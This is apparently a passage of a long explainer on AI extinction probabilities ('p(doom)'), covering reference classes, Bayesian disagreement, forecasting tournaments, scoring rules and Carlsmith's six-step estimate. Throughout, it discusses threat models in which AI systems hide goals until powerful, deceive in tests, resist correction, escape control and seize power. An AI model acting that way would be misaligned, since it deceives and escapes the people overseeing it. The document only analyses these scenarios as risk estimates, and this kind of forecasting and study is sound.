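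Neither list is much good. Lena's has only three groups, and scientists still debate why they died out. Omar's list could never have contained an extinction, because nobody would have been left to write it. But choosing a better list would require a principle, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about which past events it resembles.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only the view that probabilities are frequencies. Omar can say that his 1% is just a credence, so it doesn't have to match any frequency. But a credence of 80% would be just as coherent. If he also wants the evidence to support his credence, he has to decide which evidence counts, which means choosing between the lists again.

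The same dispute has come up in medicine, where Jonathan Fuller proposed treating a probability for an individual patient as a credence. Devanesan (2023) replied in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should guide the judgement.

Statistical methods can help with the reference class problem when somebody makes many predictions. A hospital that predicts outcomes for 100,000 patients can compare its predictions with the results for smokers, for people over 70 and for smokers over 70, and correct its predictions for any group it got wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical tools can efficiently minimise the problem at this scale, though they can't solve it for one individual. AI extinction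 would be a single case, without a large set of similar cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind". A car insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on the choice of past data, and that is precise enough for setting premiums. Omar's and Lena's estimates differ by a factor of about 80. The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. People can find past cases to compare with AI extinction, but different reasonable choices lead to such different numbers that none can be treated as the frequency.

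### World models that predict the same history

According to a newer argument, from February 2026, even a forecaster with unlimited computing power and perfect reasoning couldn't settle the number from the evidence. In this argument, a probability is "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same value given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, but the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, according to the argument.

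The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a person's credence in one explanation compared with another:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is true.

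Ana and Ben each divide their belief between two models of the world. In the "hidden goals" model, training produces AI systems that behave well until they are powerful enough not to, and the chance of catastrophe is 80%. In the "gradual correction" model, companies and governments find and fix faults as they appear, and the chance is 1%. Ana gives 90% to hidden goals and 10% to gradual correction, and Ben does the reverse. Ana's p(doom) is therefore 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 72%, while Ben's is about 9%.

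Suppose another year passes without a catastrophe. This was equally likely under both models, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Ana's odds on hidden goals stay at 9 to 1, and Ben's don't change either. However many such years they observe, Ana and Ben will stay at 72% and 9%, and the difference between them will come entirely from where they started.

The result changes quickly even if the evidence only moderately favours one model. The table shows how it changes if each new piece of evidence is independent and three times as likely under hidden goals as under gradual correction.

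| Evidence | Ana's p(doom) | Ben's p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 9% |
| Any amount with a likelihood ratio of 1 | 72% | 9% |
| One piece with a ratio of 3 | 77% | 21% |
| Five pieces with a ratio of 3 | 80% | 77% |

The argument depends heavily on the likelihood ratio being close to 1, and critics say it isn't. They imagine aliens on a planet that no meteor has ever hit, who see an object the size of the Moon heading for them. The aliens have no precedent, but they know enough physics to predict what will happen. Similarly, the critics say, people already know an enormous amount about algorithms, economics and politics, all of which bears on which account of AI is right. An ideal reasoner who had thought it all through would reach a conclusion that no longer depended much on their starting probability.

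The author answers that the aliens agree about how meteors work, whereas people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism. More data helps only if the rival accounts predict different data, and both sides have built accounts that fit everything seen so far. The two sides may even interpret the same event in opposite ways. Suppose an AI system finds thousands of security flaws in widely used software. Ana sees a dangerous new ability and doubles her odds on hidden goals. Ben sees companies fixing flaws before criminals can use them and halves his. Ana's p(doom) rises to 76% and Ben's falls to 5%, so the evidence moves them further apart.

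This answer is right about uneventful years, but it goes too far if it means that nothing observed today can count as evidence. Suppose one group's view of AI had implied a 40% chance that a system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and another group's had implied the 2.3% that superforecasters gave. A system did reach that level, which favours the first view by a ratio of about 17. Both probabilities must come from before the event, because a model adjusted afterwards to fit the data hasn't predicted it. The result is strong evidence about how fast AI improves but much weaker evidence about whether people will stay in control, since two views could agree about the Olympiad and disagree completely about control.

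The author proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs. They might accept, for example, that an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing power would make catastrophe more likely, and say by how much. If that happened, Ana and Ben would both have to raise their estimates. Agreements like this would make the evidence more informative without anyone having to wait for the catastrophe.

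The argument also concerns how the event is defined. Many definitions of existential catastrophe include a "permanent" loss of humanity's potential, and no finite stretch of history can confirm that a loss is permanent, because people might recover later. Anyone who sorts possible futures into catastrophes and non-catastrophes after seeing only part of each one will therefore get some wrong. This is a problem for broad definitions of doom, but not for a claim such as "no humans will be alive on 1 January 2100".

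### Whether any outcome could prove the number wrong

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662 Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. If he had doubled the figure, others could have found the mistake by checking the records. No comparable check could correct somebody whose p(doom) is 30%, because that estimate is consistent with AI going either well or badly.

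The same is true of a 30% chance of rain tomorrow. Neither rain nor sunshine would prove the forecast wrong, because no single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. People can, however, test the calibration of a set of forecasts. Cosmos Institute accepts this and agrees that forecasters can show their skill this way, but objects that no set of comparable events exists against which to test a p(doom). This is the reference class problem again, and it raises the question of whether skill on other topics carries over.

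Cosmos Institute also distinguishes "proximate" estimates, such as how often current safety methods fail, from the "ultimate" estimate of extinction. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could check their models linking hospital admissions to deaths against the deaths that followed. An epidemiologist who had put the infection fatality rate at 10% instead of 1% would soon have discovered the error. Researchers have shown that AI systems can behave deceptively in laboratory tests, but nobody has a tested model that turns this finding into a probability of extinction. Cosmos Institute recommends stating conjectures that could be proved wrong, such as a prediction that AI systems above a certain level of capability will resist correction.

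This is good advice, but forecasters can follow it without giving up p(doom). They can make p(doom) depend on a proximate estimate, as in the earlier forecast for 2100 that depended on whether an AI system escaped human control by 2035. Other people can score the estimated chance of an escape, although they can't score the probabilities of extinction that depend on it. If a forecaster turned out to be badly wrong about escapes, others would have a reason to distrust the extinction probabilities too.

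Cosmos Institute then argues that if p(doom) is a rough heuristic, people should stop using it in expected value calculations, and if it is a serious input to policy, it should meet the standards for one. The first claim is too strong. Engineers and investors routinely calculate with rough figures, and the results are useful as long as they reflect the uncertainty in those figures. But the objection does apply to anyone who calls the number a gut feeling when challenged and then multiplies it by eight billion lives without a margin of error.

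### What judgement can contribute

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) defends giving probabilities to events that nobody can repeat, such as Joe Biden winning the 2024 election, people landing on Mars before 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century. His opponents would use probabilities only for well-behaved cases, such as drawing a ball from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't describe how much information somebody has, and doesn't have to. For example, Maria gives 50% for both the coin and the wrestler, though she has different amounts of information about them.

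Putting numbers on beliefs can also expose contradictions that are hard to see in words. Suppose someone calls the risk of AI extinction negligible, then puts it at one in a million when pressed. They also give a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand. These answers are inconsistent, because 1% multiplied by one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times their total. They have to change at least one of the three numbers, and they can discover this without any data about extinction.

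People sometimes treat their own ignorance as evidence for a moderate number. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, how likely it is that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. Ed knows almost nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which is 700 times lower. Knowing little about AI is an equally poor reason to say 5% or 50%.

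Narayanan and Kapoor are right, in their fourth premise, that judgement has to get its evidence from somewhere. But calling the result a guess wrongly suggests that all numbers are equally arbitrary. People can use judgement to combine partial evidence that doesn't fit into one model, and to work out what they would have to believe to defend an extreme number. In the example with Ana and Ben, nobody could reach Yampolskiy's 99.99% by changing the weights on the two models, since even certainty in the hidden goals model gives only 80%. Anyone at or below 0.01% would have to give that model less than a 1-in-8,000 chance. Some theories do deserve odds that low, but the laboratory evidence of deception makes them hard to defend here. That evidence isn't enough to determine whether the hidden goals model deserves a weight of 1 in 20, which gives a p(doom) of about 5%, or 1 in 3, which gives about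 27%.

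## Whether a forecaster's record can vouch for the number

People often accept a judgement they can't check because whoever made it has usually been right, as a patient may trust a good doctor's diagnosis. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't support a probability of human extinction from AI in this way. They imagine a forecaster who has been very accurate about elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Hardly anyone would believe it, because predicting alien landings is so different from predicting elections.

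Extinction from AI is a little closer to what good forecasters know. Its probability depends on how fast AI improves, what companies build and what governments allow, and people have records on questions like these. In 2022 researchers collected extinction estimates from forecasters with strong records, and some of the same forecasters' shorter-term predictions can now be checked.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

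The Forecasting Research Institute ran this tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, they made forecasts, discussed them in teams, and revised their numbers and written reasons. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, explains that the organisers rewarded persuasive reasons as well as accuracy.

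For the tournament, extinction meant the human population falling below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. The table gives the median probabilities that AI would cause each.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
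| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' median. The differences within each group were larger. Narayanan and Kapoor report that a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Only 29 AI experts answered this question, so each quarter is about seven people, and recruiting a few different experts could have changed the median considerably. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, while the lowest quarter gave numbers too small to tell from zero on the published graph.

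The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of discussion changed few minds, even among the most active participants and with prizes for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because forecasts about the distant future carried little risk of embarrassment. The strongest believers in AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other participants were.

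Careful reasoners could also have kept disagreeing, as Ana and Ben did, if both views fitted the available evidence equally well. But that wouldn't explain why one side misjudged what the other participants thought.

The debate was also less thorough than the prizes suggest. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most. He noticed nobody with substantial machine-learning expertise among the people he dealt with. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of 59 questions, but he would have preferred to argue about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Readers discussing the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

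A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute was closer to what McCluskey wanted. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

### Paying people to predict each other

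Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to award prizes, and human survival to that date would barely help to show whose forecasts were better. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the AI experts' implies 97%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly and recommends also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgements.

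The tournament's organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts, then predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer their predictions came. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the standard version, in which organisers divide people with strong records into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. If the people in the other group are careful and well informed, the best guess at their answer should also be the best guess at the truth.

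Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can go wrong if everyone expects everyone else to be lazy. Suppose three people must say how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and each wins a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. But if one of them always does the work and the other two know it, they can win only by all saying 500 million. The other two must also believe that anyone who does the work will reach the same answer.

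Karger and colleagues also give a model in which a forecaster cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π. The forecaster does best by reporting a weighted average:

report = (α × own estimate + π × expected average of the others) ÷ (α + π)

A forecaster who estimates 10%, expects the others to average 2%, and gives both aims equal weight would report 6%. In the model this conflict doesn't arise, because everyone's information is independent and centred on the truth, so people expect the others to agree with them on average. But if all the forecasters have read the same misleading argument, they can win the prize by repeating its mistake. Participants in the 2022 tournament gave their own estimates separately, so they didn't need to move them toward what they expected from others, but they could still share a mistake.

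The method worked well in an experiment with short-term questions. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people to forecast ten outcomes less than four weeks away, such as Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. They told one group that the five people closest to the real outcomes would win $100, a second that the prizes would go to those closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third that the winners would be drawn at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On another measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person thought possible, the first group did slightly better than the second.

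But the superforecasters in the experiment were competing to predict the real outcomes, so anyone trying to match them had good reason to study oil prices. With extinction by 2100, neither group can be scored against the real outcome, so neither has the same incentive to be accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more effort brings people closer to the truth on this question. They also point out that participants in a future tournament can predict each other's answers by starting from the published medians, which could make the estimates converge without new evidence.

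In the tournament, people who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. The median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the best fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the best fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a small community who often discuss forecasts. Familiarity may not be the whole explanation, since the top scorers' estimates were below the median of either full group. Still, the result is only weak evidence that the lower numbers are closer to the truth.

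### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple algorithms, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

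The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
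| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each outcome was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, but the true ratio is much lower because the outcomes aren't independent. Language models that improve faster than expected are likely to do better on all of these tests at once.

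In climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but there the expectation made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. These results can't show whether the AI experts understood their field better or experts tend to expect rapid progress in whatever they study.

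The researchers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates deserved more trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks, though they could have missed a modest one because the participants were so similar in skill. But the tournament report, as quoted by a reader under the institute's announcement, also found that the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators. Where their forecasts match, the outcomes can't show which group is right about extinction.

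The next large set of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts 9%.

### AI progress since 2025

Forecasters missed more than the Olympiad result. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever those leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months.

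Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but often still underestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and it reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July.

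The largest misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, hard problems that each carry a $1 million prize, was about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. That September, according to Todd, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids move.

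About one in 20 of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen, and the forecaster's errors shouldn't nearly all be in the same direction. Todd's examples overlap, since better models raise both test scores and revenue, so they are fewer separate errors than they seem. They still show that a strong record on politics and economics was a poor guide to how well someone would forecast AI.

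Panel members have since revised their views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. On the scale used, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

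Respondents to the same survey also forecast the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they would take a human expert. When the survey began, the longest took 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Less than three weeks later, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and experts expect it by 2030.

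### Why better AI doesn't settle the risk

A forecaster who badly underestimated AI systems' test scores is probably wrong about when powerful AI will arrive, but may still be right about what happens afterwards.

After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster's estimate of AI extinction by 2100 then rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from the full tournament's because fewer people answered. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. So superforecasters who were certain that AGI was coming would still have disagreed strongly with the experts, mostly about what AGI would do or what people would do with it.

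The supposition covered any arrival date up to 2070, and an earlier date could be more dangerous because, as Astral Codex Ten notes, people would have less time to make such systems safe. But some tournament participants argued that AI could help with safety research. A superforecaster surprised by recent progress therefore has a reason to reconsider the 1% as well as the 0.38%, but the surprise doesn't determine the new number.

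Forecasts about the wider effects of AI have done better than forecasts about test scores. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. So a person can underestimate what AI systems can do and still be right about how much they will change the world over a given period. AI company leaders have a good record on capabilities, which is a reason to take their forecasts of new abilities seriously. But that record is little support for Amodei's 25%, because none of the questions Todd scored was about whether people would lose control of AI.

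### How many questions would expose an inflated small probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster could have an excellent record and still give a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million. They think no realistic number of forecasting questions would reveal the error.

Their example has two unnamed forecasters, here called Fay and Gus, and events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Fay always reports the true probability. Gus does too, except that he never goes below 1%. Fay is the better forecaster, but how many questions must each of them answer before she has a 95% chance of having the better average score?

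Let ε be Gus's lowest forecast, here 0.01. His forecasts differ from Fay's only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability is below ε. On those questions, his expected log score is worse than Fay's by about ε/4 on average, and his expected Brier score is worse by about ε²/3. Averaged over all questions, the gaps are only ε²/4 and ε³/3.

Gaps this small are hard to distinguish from luck. Even Fay's score varies from question to question, and Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1. The variance of an average over *N* questions is then 0.1/*N*, so its standard error is √(0.1/*N*). For the gap to be detectable, *N* must be much larger than 0.1 divided by the square of the gap. The number of questions needed therefore grows as 1/ε⁴ for the log score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that is on the order of 100 million questions for the log score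 and a trillion for the Brier score.

This calculation gives Fay and Gus different questions, so Fay can fall behind because hers happened to turn out badly. In most tournaments, people answer the same questions. Fay and Gus would then make identical forecasts on 99% of them and get identical scores on those, whatever happened. Only the questions with probabilities below 1% would affect the gap between their scores.

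Let *D* be Fay's log score minus Gus's on a shared question with true probability *p*. If *p* is at least ε, *D* is zero. If *p* is below ε and the event doesn't happen, Fay gains ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)), which is roughly ε − *p*. If the event does happen, *D* is ln(*p*/ε), which is negative because Fay thought it less likely than Gus did. Averaging over all values of *p* gives:

mean of *D* = ∫₀^ε [(1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) + *p* ln(*p*/ε)] d*p* ≈ ε²/4

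variance of *D* ≈ ∫₀^ε *p* (ln(*p*/ε))² d*p* = ε²/4

After *N* questions, Fay's expected lead is *N*ε²/4 and its standard deviation is √(*N*ε²/4). She has about a 95% chance of being ahead when the expected lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

*N* = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 10.8/ε² ≈ 108,000

The same steps for the Brier score give a mean of ε³/3 and a variance of about ε⁴/3, so *N* is 1.645² × 3/ε², or about 81,000.

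| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | order of 1/ε⁴, or 100 million | order of 1/ε⁶, or 1 trillion |
| The same questions for both | 10.8/ε², or about 108,000 | 8.1/ε², or about 81,000 |

A simple count shows why about 100,000 is enough. Of 108,000 questions, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%. These average 0.5%, so about five of the events happen. Gus gave each of them 1%, which implies about 11. (With so few events, the normal approximation behind the 95% is rough.)

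So Gus's fault is detectable, but few human records are long enough to reveal it. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes around 100 questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. If the true probabilities of those 100 events were spread evenly, only about one would be below 1%. Answering 108,000 questions at ten a day would take almost 30 years.

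AI forecasters could answer that many questions, and on ordinary ones they are now about as good as the best people. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters, but the margin was not statistically significant. There are also enough questions to ask. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts. Organisers could also test people with far fewer questions by choosing only rare events, such as the failure of a particular large bank within a month. If all the true probabilities were below 1%, about 1,080 shared questions would be enough.

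The number of questions needed rises quickly as probabilities get smaller. To detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below one in 10,000, a tournament with evenly spread probabilities would need about a billion shared questions. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that scoring rules also encourage high estimates, because someone who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinitely bad log score. They advise a forecaster with a wide range to report a figure towards its upper end. But someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 2% has a credence of about 1%, and reporting that credence gives them the best expected log score. They haven't inflated their estimate, even though it is about 100 times the lower figure.

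A long record on bank failures and other rare events could show that a forecaster doesn't habitually give a 1% chance to events whose real chance is one in a million. It couldn't show whether 3% or 0.38% is the better estimate for AI extinction, since someone who judges bank failures well might not judge AI well. Testing that directly would take about 100 independent possible events similar to AI extinction. If each had a 3% chance, there would be a 5% chance that none happened, compared with 68% if each had a 0.38% chance. People can't run that test because nobody would survive the first extinction.

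## Estimates built by multiplying the probabilities of several steps

A forecaster who can't judge the chance of AI catastrophe directly may find smaller questions easier, such as whether companies will have strong reasons to build powerful AI. Several people have therefore split the catastrophe into steps, given each step a probability and multiplied the probabilities.

For this to work, each probability must assume that all the earlier steps have already happened:

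P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Suppose a town has a 20% chance of a storm next week, and a 50% chance of a flood if the storm comes. The chance of both is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Floods without storms are rare, so the overall chance of a flood is 11%. Multiplying 20% by that 11% would give 2.2%, which is far too low for the chance of both, because storms cause most of the floods.

### Carlsmith's six steps

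*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, uses this method to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control and take power by 2070. The report considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

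Open Philanthropy also asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith (2021) collects in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The table includes three of these reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; and David Thorstad, a philosopher. It also gives the median answers of superforecasters, from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). Each step's probability is conditional on the steps above it.

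| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
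| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate given | about 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he used low and high values for every step, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what was on his mind. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to over 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Fairly small changes to the steps could have produced this increase. For example, probabilities of 75%, 92%, 46%, 75%, 46% and 95% multiply to just over 10%, and none is more than 12 percentage points above his original figure.

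Small differences between reviewers on each step also multiply into large differences overall. Kokotajlo's probability is never more than five times Garfinkel's for any one step, but the product of his six probabilities is more than 100 times Garfinkel's. The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

The method is better at showing where people disagree than at settling the total. The superforecasters' estimate was only 1%, but they were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps, so general scepticism about AI doesn't explain the low figure. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people would stop dangerous systems before they took over. They also gave only 40% to the claim that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that as largely an ethical question, so he had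 less reason to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Why a long chain can give too low a total

Yudkowsky calls one common error in these estimates the "multiple-stage fallacy". A person can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and giving each a moderate probability. Ten steps at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten at 95% multiply to 60%. People may hesitate to say 95% even when the earlier steps have made the next one almost certain. They may also estimate a step without fully assuming that the earlier ones have happened, like someone who gives the usual chance of a flood after being told that a storm has arrived.

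Soares, who shared this worry, used fewer steps. He gave an 85% chance to people being able to build the systems, 95% to safety being the harder task, and 95% to a catastrophe if both were true, which multiply to 77%. He also argued that survival, not catastrophe, needs many things to go right. If survival had six requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, humanity would have a 53% chance of surviving. Multiplying steps can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk, depending on whether the steps are requirements for survival or for catastrophe.

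Carlsmith replies that a direct guess can hide how many conditions an event depends on. As a check, he regrouped his argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and admits he was used to thinking in six steps.

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians. Medians can produce such a gap without anyone making a mistake, so these figures are weaker evidence of the fallacy than they seem. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% for both. Multiplying each person's estimates gives 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. But the median for each step is 10%, and multiplying those medians gives only 1%.

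A chain can also give too low a total because it leaves out other routes to disaster. A reader's comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the version that Carlsmith posted for feedback, objected that he treated a 5% chance of all six steps happening as a 5% chance of any catastrophe from power-seeking AI. The full calculation is:

P(catastrophe) = P(all six steps) + P(not all six) × P(catastrophe if not all six)

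If the last term were 2%, the total would be 5% + 0.95 × 2%, or 6.9%. Carlsmith accepts that his product is a lower bound, because somebody might, for example, release a dangerous AI system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, but he leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse an AI system they still control. One reviewer, the forecaster Eli Lifland, gave 30% to Carlsmith's scenario and about 35–40% to an existential catastrophe involving AI by any route.

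### Six uncertain steps

The total also depends on whether the steps share a cause. Suppose Nora splits a catastrophe into six steps and thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. She would then give any single step a 50% probability.

If the six steps are independent, learning that one has a probability of 0.9 gives no information about the others. The table shows what the total could be.

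| Steps at 0.9 | Chance of this | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 in 64 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 in 64 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 in 64 | 0.07% |
| 2 | 15 in 64 | 0.008% |
| 1 | 6 in 64 | 0.0009% |
| 0 | 1 in 64 | 0.0001% |

The mean of these totals, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, and the median is about 0.07%. The true risk has an 89% chance of being below 1%. More than half of the mean comes from the case in which all six steps are at 0.9.

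Suppose instead that one underlying fact determines all six steps, such as whether researchers can reliably control what an AI system tries to do. If they can't, each step has a probability of 90%, and the probability of all six is 53%. If they can, each step has a probability of 10%, and the probability of all six is one in a million. The mean of these two results is about 27%, which is 17 times as high as before, although Nora would still give any one step a probability of 50%.

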